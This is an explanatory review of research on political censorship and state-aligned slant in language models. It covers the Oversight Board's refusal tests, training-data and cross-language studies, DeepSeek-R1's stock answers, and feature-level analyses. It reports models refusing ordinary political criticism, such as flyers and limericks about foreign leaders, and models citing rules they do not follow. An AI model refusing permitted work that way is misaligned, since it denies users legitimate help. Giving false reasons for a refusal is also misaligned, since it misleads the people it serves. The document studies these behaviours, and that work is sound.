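Eight of the ten models were American, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and the other two were from DeepSeek. Each model received seven requests. Two were for criticism, one as a protest flyer and one as a satirical limerick. Three were for yes-or-no opinions on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support them, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against them. The last two were for an argument justifying violence against the leader or institution and a limerick depicting or endorsing it.

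The requests covered ten countries and territories. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey have laws against criticising the authorities and actively enforce them, so the Oversight Board classed them as restrictive. It classed Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States as permissive because they have no such laws or rarely use them. Each had four targets: a high office, a named leader, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. With five repeats, this gave

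10 models × 7 requests × 10 places × 4 targets × 5 repeats = 14,000 requests

of which 13,524 produced an answer. The rest failed for technical reasons.

The Board sent every request in English from Australia in March 2026, through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, which ran mostly on American servers. It switched off the optional content filters and wrote the system instructions itself, telling each model to follow the user's instructions exactly. The refusals therefore almost certainly came from the models' weights, not from a provider filter or a company's hidden instructions. The companies' own apps add filters and hidden instructions, so their users may see more or fewer refusals.

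The Board counted flyers that praised the target or stayed neutral as refusals, which would count as omission or state-aligned framing under the definitions used here. Most refusals were short and explicit, however, and the automatic labels matched those of human reviewers in 97% of a sample of 390 answers.

### Large differences between models

On average, the models refused 34% of the requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive countries and 14% of those about permissive ones. Calvert (2026) reports in *Chilling Political Dissent* that the rate for China was 45%. The gap would remain without DeepSeek's two models, with averages of about 34% and 16%.

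| Model | Refused, restrictive countries | Refused, permissive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 59% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 30% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 24% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

"Claude Sonnet 4" is the Board's shorthand for version 4.5. The two models missing from the table, Claude Opus 4 (version 4.1) and GPT-5 mini, also refused many requests about permissive countries. Opus refused nearly half of those about Chile, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Models like Opus and GPT-5.2 seem reluctant to write political attacks on anyone. Only the models with a wide gap between the two columns treated restrictive governments differently from permissive ones.

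In the Board's regression, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries. The 95% confidence interval, 2.75 to 27.1, is wide partly because the regression compared only ten places. The raw percentages, which pool very different models, give an odds ratio of about 3.2.

Counting places instead of answers still makes chance an unlikely explanation. The four highest refusal rates were all for restrictive countries, Taiwan came fifth, and the last restrictive country came sixth. If the classification made no difference, the restrictive countries would rank at least this high in only 2 of the

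C(10,5) = 252

possible arrangements, or 0.8%. But the two groups also differ in wealth, political system and how much English-language criticism of them exists, so the ranking doesn't show that speech laws were the reason.

### Which leaders the models would criticise

The contrast is sharpest for flyers against named leaders. The table gives the number of refusals in five attempts for three of the American models.

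| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| King Sihamoni, Cambodia | not given | 5 | 5 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
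| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five refusals compared with none is a clear difference even in such a small sample, but all five attempts used the same wording, and a different wording might have produced another result.

Speech laws predict these refusals only roughly. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting its president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama wrote every flyer against Erdogan. Taiwan protects political speech, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of all requests for criticism of Taiwanese targets, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Refusing to criticise Lai does not help Beijing, which regards him as a separatist. Claude may have treated anything about the Taiwan dispute as sensitive, whichever side the criticism would have helped.

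### DeepSeek refused about as often but gave different opinions

DeepSeek's models refused to criticise restrictive governments about as often as Gemini 3 Pro and Llama did, and less often than Claude Sonnet 4. Refusal rates alone would therefore show little that was distinctively Chinese about DeepSeek's models.

The yes-or-no questions produced a very different result. The Oversight Board counted as favourable any answer that a government had done well or deserved support, or that there were no good reasons to protest against it. DeepSeek-V3 gave favourable answers to all 60 questions about China. DeepSeek-R1 answered 56 of them, 84% favourably. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 31, 3% favourably, and Grok 4 Fast answered all 60, 2% favourably.

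Only 2% of DeepSeek-R1's answers about Turkey were favourable, so it was not deferential to restrictive governments in general. The content rules that apply to DeepSeek could easily account for its answers about China, but they less obviously explain why both of its models also gave mostly favourable answers about Cambodia.

### Why a model's stated reason is weak evidence

Some refusals cited a law. Gemini 3 Pro replied that it could not produce anything that "critiques the King of Thailand or violates lèse-majesté laws", which make it a crime to insult a monarch. Thailand imprisons people under its law, but the request came from Australia, where that law does not apply.

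When a model cites lèse-majesté to explain a refusal about the Thai king, this does not show that the law caused the refusal. The model writes its explanation in the same way as any other text, by choosing likely tokens, and has no access to a record of its training. "Lèse-majesté" is a likely phrase to follow such a refusal whether or not the law influenced the decision.

Models also cited rules that they did not follow. When Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a flyer against Erdogan, it wrote that its policy "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it made flyers against Trump and King Charles. Llama's explanations ranged from illegality to possible harm, and many of its refusals gave no reason.

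Another problem is that each flyer request began by saying there was a protest in the country concerned, but did not tell the model that the user was in Australia. A model could reasonably have assumed that someone was about to hand out the flyer in Bangkok, where Thai law applies. The Oversight Board warns that demonstrators in Brisbane might struggle to get help with a flyer about China or Saudi Arabia. This is plausible, but the Board did not test requests about a protest in Brisbane.

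The limericks avoid this problem because the request didn't place the user anywhere. Models generally refused them less often than the flyers, but the headline figures of 34% and 14% combine the two. Repeating the flyer requests with every protest moved to Brisbane would be a simple way to test how much the location mattered.

### Refusals by image generators

The Board asked only for text, although flyers usually have a picture. Its results could still matter for images, because newer image generators use a language model to interpret the request before drawing. If that model refuses to write a flyer against a leader, it may not pass on a request to illustrate one either.

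The closest evidence about images comes from *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, a September 2026 study of how commercial generators rewrite users' prompts. The researchers requested each of 280 everyday subjects, 20 of them political (such as "an opposition politician"), in 31 combinations of language and place. They also recorded refusals.

When tested in January 2025, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 refused mainly political prompts. The refusal rate was 72% for China, 66% for Taiwan, 52% for Ukraine in Ukrainian, 50% for Russia and less than 17% for the English-speaking settings. These prompts asked for pictures of political subjects without asking for criticism, so DALL-E 3 was more restrictive in this respect than the models that refused to make the Board's flyers.

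The high refusal rates for Taiwan and Ukraine, both democracies, again don't fit a simple pattern of deference to repressive laws. The effects of language and place are also hard to separate, because each prompt was in a language of the place it described. Refusal rates weren't high for English prompts about India, a non-Western setting. DALL-E 3's safeguards may have worked differently on translated text, or OpenAI may have considered Indian politics less sensitive than Chinese politics.

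Google's Imagen 4, tested in March 2026, refused none of the 8,960 prompts. One passage in the study mistakenly calls it Imagen 3. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, tested in April 2026, refused no more than 20% of prompts in any category and showed no major skew between places. It received almost the same prompts as DALL-E 3, in the same languages, so DALL-E 3's skew must have come from something specific to that model, such as its safeguards or training, rather than being an unavoidable result of asking in Chinese or Russian.

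OpenAI has replaced both DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 with newer image systems, and no one seems to have published a comparable test of the current ones. A good test would request protest posters against the same ten leaders, with the same protest location each time. It would also need to request neutral portraits, to distinguish refusals to criticise a leader from a general rule against depicting real politicians.

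### Possible causes

Several of the results are consistent with caution about users' safety. Models refused requests for flyers, which someone might carry at a protest, more often than requests for limericks. When models said there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments. Llama often advised against protesting against restrictive governments, but it never said that such a government deserved support, and it usually cited human rights.

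Caution doesn't explain all of these refusals, though. A limerick about Xi puts an Australian at little risk, and there is no obvious safety reason to refuse criticism of Lai. Even where the danger is real, a model could write the flyer and add a warning about the law, which would leave the decision to the person taking the risk.

A model could also learn from its training data to link certain leaders with danger or illegality. English-language reporting on the Thai monarchy often mentions the lèse-majesté law, so a model could learn this link without the company intending it. State media in the training data is a less likely cause, since the requests were all in English and the American models' opinions of China were mostly unfavourable.

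Gemini 3 Flash refused no requests, while Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of those about restrictive countries. Both models come from the same company and generation and probably learned from similar data, so the difference more likely arose in later training. The Oversight Board likewise suggests that training data may explain the weaker patterns and later training the more consistent ones.

Company policy is therefore a strong candidate explanation, though the policy need not deliberately target criticism of particular leaders. All six companies tell users not to break local laws. A company that rewarded its model for respecting such rules, or for avoiding "sensitive" political content, could end up with a model that refuses to criticise leaders in countries that punish criticism. This could happen simply because raters judged a flyer against the Thai king to be riskier than one against Trump.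 Anthropic says that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, so it presumably didn't intend the results for Claude Sonnet 4.

There is no direct evidence of government pressure on the American companies. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, notes that the study doesn't show that Beijing manipulated the companies' models. Suzor, one of the Board members behind the research, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checks by the companies could explain many of the effects. The American government's purchasing rules don't require such refusals either.

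A foreign speech law can affect a model's answers even when it does not bind the company that made the model. The law makes criticism dangerous in one country, and people write about that danger or consider it when they judge answers. The model then learns to avoid the subject and refuses to discuss it with users everywhere. The Board calls this "censorship-by-proxy". The term describes the effect better than the cause, since nobody has shown that any government asked for the refusals.

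Social media companies can limit the reach of such a law by hiding a post only in the country that bans it. A model's weights are the same everywhere, so a refusal learned in training applies to every user and carries over to many of the products built on the model. A developer building an app for Australian activists could try to override the refusal with system instructions, but the Board's instruction to follow the user's request exactly was not enough to do so.

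### The Board's interests and the response to the study

Meta pays for the Board through a trust it can't revoke and, according to the Board's report, had no role in the research. The report doesn't appear to favour Meta, since Llama had one of the widest gaps in the test. The test did not include Meta's newer model, Muse Spark.

The Board's search for a new role is a more relevant interest. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta cut the Board's funding in 2026 and told members that the funding might end after 2028. Carozza, the Board's co-chair, writes in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta has secured the Board's operations until then. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026) reports that the Board hopes to extend its work to AI companies,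 none of which has publicly shown interest. In October the Board addressed AI developers directly in *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

The Board wants to oversee AI companies, so it benefits from finding a problem that needs oversight. This could have influenced its choice of countries and its emphasis on "censorship", but it is unlikely to have produced differences as large as those for Claude Sonnet 4 or Llama. The Board published its prompts and listed the exact model versions, so others can repeat the test while those versions remain available.

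Published criticism of the report has been mild. Engadget doubted that it would achieve much, because the Board has no formal power over the other companies. Calvert praised the report and stressed that the causes remain unresolved. He contrasted its data with a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about AI companies that secretly distort factual answers for ideological reasons. He wrote that all but one of the agency's examples were hypothetical.

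Meta declined to comment to Osmonbekov, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not respond. Only the companies could say whether the refusals followed from a written policy.

### What the Board wants companies to disclose

The Oversight Board makes five main proposals. AI companies should:

- disclose government requests that affect a model's output, and how they responded, at every stage from training to use;
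- publish a policy on government demands that conflict with international human rights law;
- tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has influenced an answer, and name the country and restriction;
- look for speech restrictions that a model has learned unintentionally, then report and correct them;
- explain their approach to safety and risk to business and government customers in standard documents such as system cards.

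These proposals are not binding. The Board issues binding recommendations only to Meta, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* (2026).

The first proposal follows the practice of Google, Meta and X, which already publish information about government requests to remove content. It would be useful even if a company had nothing to report. If Anthropic stated that no government had asked it to restrict criticism of Xi, for example, outsiders could largely set aside direct pressure as an explanation for refusals. The proposal would work less well for companies such as DeepSeek, whose government might not allow them to publish its instructions.

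AI companies would find it harder to provide notices to users. A platform that removes a post at a government's request knows which request it acted on, and an AI company can likewise identify the rule behind a filter or a system instruction. But if a refusal comes from the model's weights, the company may not know the cause, and a notice written by the model would be no more reliable than the explanations that the Board warns against.

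The fourth proposal is more practical for learned refusals because a company can measure them without knowing their cause. The company could run matched requests about many countries before each release and publish the refusal rates in the system card. The Board's test needed only 14,000 short answers from ten models, so the cost would be small for any of these companies.

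## How state positions enter training data and model weights

A company can unintentionally build a model that favours a government, even if the government demands nothing of it. When a government controls newspapers and websites, developers who collect training text from the web pick up the official wording. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this process in six studies, five centred on China and one covering 37 other countries.

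### Official wording in web data

The first study looked for official wording in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. Waight and colleagues compared its roughly 189 million Chinese documents with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contained about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts, and the other contained about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

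Two documents matched if they shared enough five-word sequences. If no sequence repeats within a document, the score is

shared sequences / √(sequences in first × sequences in second)

and the threshold was 0.2. For example, a web page with 400 sequences and an article with 500 would match if they shared 100, since 100 / √(400 × 500) ≈ 0.22. Most matching pages therefore contained copied passages, not whole articles. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying.

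About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. The share was much higher for political subjects, reaching 24% for one keyword about leaders and institutions, while pages about football and the weather stayed near the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer that excluded those sites would still collect most of the matching pages.

The study also found 12 times as many matches as passages copied from Chinese-language Wikipedia when the researchers searched for both in the same way. It also reports a ratio of 41 to 1, but that overstates the contrast because it compares passages copied anywhere on the web with pages from Wikipedia's own site.

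Outsiders can't search the training data of GPT or Claude, so the second study tested whether five commercial models could complete official phrases from memory. The researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases distinctive of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words, and counted near copies of the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as large a share as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The official phrases were no easier to predict than the others, so the models had probably seen them in training.

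These two studies show that official text is in one open collection and probably in commercial training data too, but not that it changes what models say about politics. A model that can complete a slogan may still criticise it when asked.

### Training Llama 2 on scripted news

The third study tested the effect directly. Waight and colleagues took Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese text, and gave separate copies further training on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

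- news articles scripted by the government;
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, similar in topic, year and length;
- other web text from CulturaX.

The researchers then gave every copy the same training in following English instructions and asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. They used GPT-4o to compare the answers with those of a copy that had not been trained on the Chinese documents.

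After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to Beijing nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. Training on unscripted news or web text also made answers more favourable, but less so. As an example, the researchers asked the original model and versions trained on 64,000 documents whether China is an autocracy. The original and the version trained on web text said yes. The version trained on unscripted news said no and described a hybrid system, while the version trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

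The copies differed only in their Chinese documents, so that difference caused this result. The comparison with unscripted news also suggests that official scripts have an effect beyond that of ordinary coverage of the same subjects.

It is much harder to say how large the effect would be in a commercial model. The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. The researchers saved the model after every 100 training steps of 64 documents, so 6,400 articles was their first measurement, not a threshold. Text seen late in training also tends to influence a model more, and Llama 2 had little other Chinese text to offset the articles. A commercial developer mixes state media with far more material and then trains the model further on chosen answers.

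The effect was strongest in Simplified Chinese, followed by Traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. It was stronger in those that share more tokens with Simplified Chinese. A Japanese user might therefore get answers influenced by Chinese state media without asking a question in Chinese.

### The same questions in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned official positions mainly from Chinese text, questions in Chinese should produce more favourable answers than the same questions in English. In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 70 questions about China in both languages. They translated each pair of answers into a single language so that nine research assistants could not tell which language each answer was originally in. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions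 about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

The researchers then used model judges to test more models on a larger set of questions. The answer to the Chinese-language question was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Correcting the judges' scores with a sample of human labels barely changed the results.

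The fifth study repeated the test with questions real people had asked. It used 822 prompts from ChatGPT users and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi or the Communist Party. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

Because the researchers controlled the language of each question, these two studies show that language changes the answer, but not that state media are the reason. Chinese writers might describe China more warmly than English-speaking writers do even without state involvement. In several models, questions in Chinese also produced more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. Chinese state media would be expected to produce this result, though ordinary Chinese opinion could too.

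The results fit the rise in state-aligned framing that Yang and colleagues found when they questioned French and American image-reading models in Chinese.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern in other countries that are home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Norway. The national media there probably supply much of a model's training text about local politics in that language. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to two GPT and two Claude models, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with each country's press freedom score from Reporters Without Borders.

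The less free a country's press was, the more answers in its national language tended to favour the government compared with answers in English. Where the press was freest, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. For example, there may be so little Turkmen text online that official pages make up most of it. Censorship also removes critical writing, and the study can't separate the effect of its absence from the effect of official text.

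The researchers ruled out the explanation that models are more positive about every government in certain languages. When they asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, the pattern did not appear.

Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six. Their argument is fairly strong for China, where the Llama experiment shows how state media text could influence a model. For the other countries it relies on analogy, since nobody has run a similar experiment with state media from countries such as Turkmenistan or Vietnam.

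### Newer models, and DeepSeek's small language gap

Companies have replaced most of the models in these studies, so the researchers reran three of the tests in 2026. *Model Audit* found that all nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more favourable in Chinese than in English towards Chinese leaders and institutions. *Cross-National Audit* again found more favourable answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

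*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more official phrases than older ones. Changes to the test may explain part of this increase. The newer models were explicitly told to continue the text without comment, and could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. The scoring now also accepts a match anywhere in the answer, so a longer answer has more chances to match.

The original studies sent refusals to the judge like any other answer, while the rerun drops any question that a model refused in either language. In the test of 37 countries, this removed 33.6% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.5% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's results therefore cover only the two-thirds of questions that it answered in both languages.

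On questions about China, DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was the more favourable one in only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers are already so favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* measures how favourable they are by comparing different models' answers in the same language. It gives each model a strength s in each language, so that the chance of A's answer being more favourable than B's is

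s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

An average entry has a strength of 1. DeepSeek V4 Pro has a strength of about 40 in both languages, so it would give the more favourable answer in about 98% (40/41) of comparisons with an average entry.

The language gap measures only how much a model's slant changes with the language, so a model with a small gap can still strongly favour Beijing in both English and Chinese. Suppose one model had a strength of 40 in English and 58 in Chinese, where a higher strength means answers more favourable to Beijing. Its Chinese answer would be more favourable in 58/98, or 59%, of comparisons. A second model with strengths of 0.5 and 2 would reach 80%, although it was far less favourable to Beijing in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses official language even in English, describing China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy".

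DeepSeek's choice of data or its later training seems a more likely cause of such a strong slant in English than Chinese-language training text, because the American models also learned from Chinese text and are much less slanted. In the original paper, DeepSeek-R1 likewise gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o on 99% of questions, in both languages.

### DeepSeek-R1 without DeepSeek's servers

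Naseh and colleagues tested R1 using its downloadable weights, which avoided the filters on DeepSeek's own service. They gathered questions on sensitive Chinese subjects from Reddit, Twitter and a language model, and discarded any that one of three American models flagged as harmful. Of the rest, they kept the 10,030 that R1 censored.

R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step on these questions. In 97.3% of cases it gave a stock statement favourable to China, such as that Taiwan has been an "inalienable part of China's sacred territory" since ancient times. It openly refused only 2.7% of the questions.

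The researchers kept only questions that R1 had censored, so the total of 10,030 doesn't show how often it censors. To measure rates, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 subjects. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward.

The researchers also put the 10,030 questions to R1 in other languages and to related models.

| Model and language | Share censored |
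|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, English | 100%, by selection |
| DeepSeek-R1, Chinese | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Korean | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Farsi | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 on Microsoft's Azure, English | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models trained on R1's answers, English | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B, run locally, English | 0.13%, counting only clear refusals |

The researchers chose questions that had failed in English, so almost any other version of them, even a reworded English one, would probably have failed less often. The lower rates in Korean and Farsi therefore don't show that R1 is most restrictive in English.

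Most of QwQ-32B's censorship came from its host, whereas R1's was in the weights. QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 questions when the researchers ran it themselves, but Alibaba's web chatbot censored many more with the same model. Hosts also accounted for most of the censorship in some of the image-reading models that Ryan and colleagues tested.

R1 showed no sign of censorship when the researchers asked it to summarise or translate articles that had been deleted from the Chinese internet, so its censorship training seems to have targeted direct questions. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that censored Chinese models sometimes answer correctly, which means at least some of the censored facts are in their weights.

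A model can learn to censor a subject from very little data. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science changed little, but it also censored more questions on other subjects related to China. A company that trained a model to avoid one subject could therefore easily make it avoid others by accident.

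### Political features in Chinese and American models

Researchers can also look for signs of political training in a model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. A feature is a pattern in those numbers that appears when the model processes a particular kind of content, such as legal language or French.

One way to look for such patterns is with a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers a model computes for a question to predict whether the question is politically sensitive. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found that probes perfectly separated 24 sensitive questions from 24 ordinary ones in all nine models tested. This proves very little, because with thousands of numbers per question and only 48 questions, a classifier can separate almost any two groups. When Frank shuffled the labels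 at random, the probe still scored 100%.

A better test is to train the probe on five sensitive subjects and try it on a sixth. At the best layer, accuracy was still between 94% and 100%, so the models seemed to represent political sensitivity in general. But Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 99%, as high as most of the Chinese models. A model can represent a question about Tiananmen as sensitive without censoring the answer.

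Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared two models directly, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They ran both on the same web pages and chat logs, then trained a separate network to rebuild each model's internal numbers from a large dictionary of features. The dictionary had three parts, so that

Llama's activity ≈ shared features + Llama-only features

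Qwen's activity ≈ shared features + Qwen-only features

Only a few features could be active at once, so the network had to find patterns useful for describing many texts. A language model then labelled each feature based on the passages that activated it most.

The features found only in Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and criticism of Chinese lending as a "debt trap". Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, the idea that the United States is superior to other countries.

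Because a feature's label could be wrong, the researchers also strengthened each feature while the model was writing. Qwen refused a question about Tiananmen Square at first, but produced propaganda when the Party feature was strengthened. Strengthening the exceptionalism feature made Llama replace a balanced answer with a claim of American superiority. Across 30 prompts for each feature, the ratings changed strongly in the model that had the feature and hardly at all in the other.

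These tests show that the features can cause political content, which is stronger evidence than a probe gives. They don't show how much each feature shapes ordinary answers. Llama's answer was balanced until the researchers intervened, whereas Qwen refused even before they did. Finding a politically loaded feature in both models therefore doesn't mean they are equally slanted.

The method also doesn't show where a feature came from, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about this. Meta released Llama 3.1 a year before the American order on political neutrality, and no known government rule required the model to praise the United States, so its pro-American feature more likely came from ordinary training text. Qwen's Party feature could have the same origin, so finding it isn't by itself evidence of a state mandate.

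There are other reasons for caution. The researchers were looking for political features because earlier work had led them to expect some, and most of the features exclusive to one model had no meaningful effect on its behaviour. The Party feature appeared in all five training runs of the dictionary, the American one in four, and the narrower Chinese ones in only two or three. A feature "exclusive" to Qwen is one that Llama doesn't represent in a matching way, though Llama may still have the concept.

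A second comparison found a similar Party feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because DeepSeek built that model on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base, and the feature may come from that base rather than from DeepSeek.

### What models built on Chinese ones inherit

Developers outside China often build on Chinese open-weight models because the models are capable and their licences allow commercial use. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) found 19 models built this way that six companies in Japan had released by July 2025. All 19 were based on models from Alibaba or DeepSeek. Developers typically train the Chinese model further on Japanese text and then on example answers.

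Ito and Takaguchi tested four of these derived models, all based on Qwen, along with 17 Chinese models and four versions of Llama. They asked each model 300 questions in Chinese from the political part of the 2024 Fudan test set. A program counted refusals, such as "I cannot answer", and reservations, such as "As an AI language model".

| Models | Refusal or reservation |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models, average | 40.7% |
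| Nine Qwen models among them, range | 29.7% to 67.0% |
| Derived models A and B | 0% each |
| Derived model C | 11.0% |
| Derived model D | 35.7% |
| Four Llama models, average | 5.8% |
| Llama 2 13B alone | 21.3% |

The derived models had an average refusal rate of 11.7%, but none was close to it. Model D refused about as often as a typical Chinese model, while A and B never refused. Some answers from C and D also repeated Beijing's position. Model C described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China, and D described the Uyghur independence movement as illegal and violent.

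Some of the refusals may not be political, because some questions ask for help with deception, such as how to use false information to win support for Uyghur independence. A model with ordinary safety training might refuse these, which probably explains much of Llama 2 13B's refusal rate. The program also couldn't detect state-aligned framing, but the researchers read individual answers and confirmed that A and B had lost much of their political character.

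It is unclear why the four models differ so much. All of them had further training on Japanese text, so that alone can't explain the differences. Some developers may have started from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had not yet trained to answer questions. Such a version might contain official wording from its training data but few learned refusals. Ito and Takaguchi don't name the four models, so readers can't compare each with the model it was built from.

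They also asked their questions only in Chinese, although the models are meant for Japanese users. Two of the 19 derived models can read images, and the Japanese company Karakuri built both on an image-reading version of Qwen2.5. The study tested only text, so it is unknown whether these two describe political photographs the way the Qwen model does.

Deliberate retraining can have a much larger effect. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove its censorship and released the result as R1-1776. When Naseh and colleagues gave it their 10,030 questions, it showed none of R1's censorship patterns. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reasonably concludes that R1's censorship is part of the model itself but that retraining can remove it.

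Retraining did not make the answers reliable, however. Naseh and colleagues compared R1-1776's answers to 600 of the questions with uncensored answers they had obtained from the original R1. Two OpenAI models, used as judges, rated the original's answers more accurate in 58% and 62.5% of cases. These ratings are relative, so they don't show how often either version was wrong. But a model that has stopped refusing may still invent facts about the subjects it used to avoid. In one answer, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

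## How far the differences can be traced to government rules

A test on downloaded weights can show that a refusal or an official phrase is part of the model, but not why the company trained it that way or whether anyone intended the result. Chinese models fall under different rules from American and French ones, but they also differ in training data, company policies, customers and abilities.

### Five explanations

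The effect of a rule is the difference between the model a company released and the one it would have released without the rule. Nobody can observe the second model, so researchers look for patterns that the rule would produce but other possible causes would not.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| State mandate | Restrictions that match the rule's categories, grow after it takes effect, and weaken in versions it doesn't cover | Releases before and after a rule; domestic and export versions; company records |
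| Training data | A slant that changes with the language of the question and also appears in foreign models that learned from the same text | One model questioned in several languages; versions saved before the later training |
| Company caution | Refusals of risky-looking requests about many countries, and large differences between companies under one law | Matched requests about several countries |
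| Market | Behaviour that depends on who the customers are, even where no rule applies | Versions sold to different customers in one country |
| Failure to recognise the image | Vague or mistaken descriptions, including of obscure pictures with no political content | Asking the model to name the subject; equally famous foreign pictures |

Government rules overlap with other explanations, such as gaps in training data and company caution. China's standard calls for companies to clean their training data, which may create such gaps. A company may also be cautious because the regulator can punish it.

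A law that applies to every Chinese company can't explain why the companies differ so much. In *InfoOps Bench*, three Chinese models' compliance dropped sharply on criticism of China, while GLM-5.2's barely changed. Among the 15 models from other countries, the change ranged from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 14, so the three Chinese models were far outside the range that occurs without a Chinese mandate and GLM-5.2 was inside it. The law may explain the Chinese models' average drop, while company choices explain the differences between them.

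A model can refuse far more than any rule requires. Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and they suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao may have been the reason. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes separating political restriction from ordinary safety caution by masking the political intent of a request, or erasing political concepts from the model's internal representation of it, and checking whether refusals fall. A fall would show that politics mattered, but not whether the government or the company wanted the restriction.

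Training data other than state media text can also carry a government's influence. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) describes work by Yang and Roberts on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopaedia that developers use in place of the blocked Chinese Wikipedia. They found that word representations learned from Baidu Baike had weaker associations with democracy and freedom.

Comparing a model before and after its later training helps to test this explanation. A "base" version has learned only to continue text, and the company then tunes it to answer questions. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found that the base and tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 diverge on subjects that are sensitive in China, while a pair of Llama 2 versions does not. If the original training text were the whole cause, the two Qwen versions should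 have been more alike, so later training seems to have contributed, though not necessarily on purpose. For example, a model could pick up restrictions by accident if a company tuned it on answers from another model that was censored.

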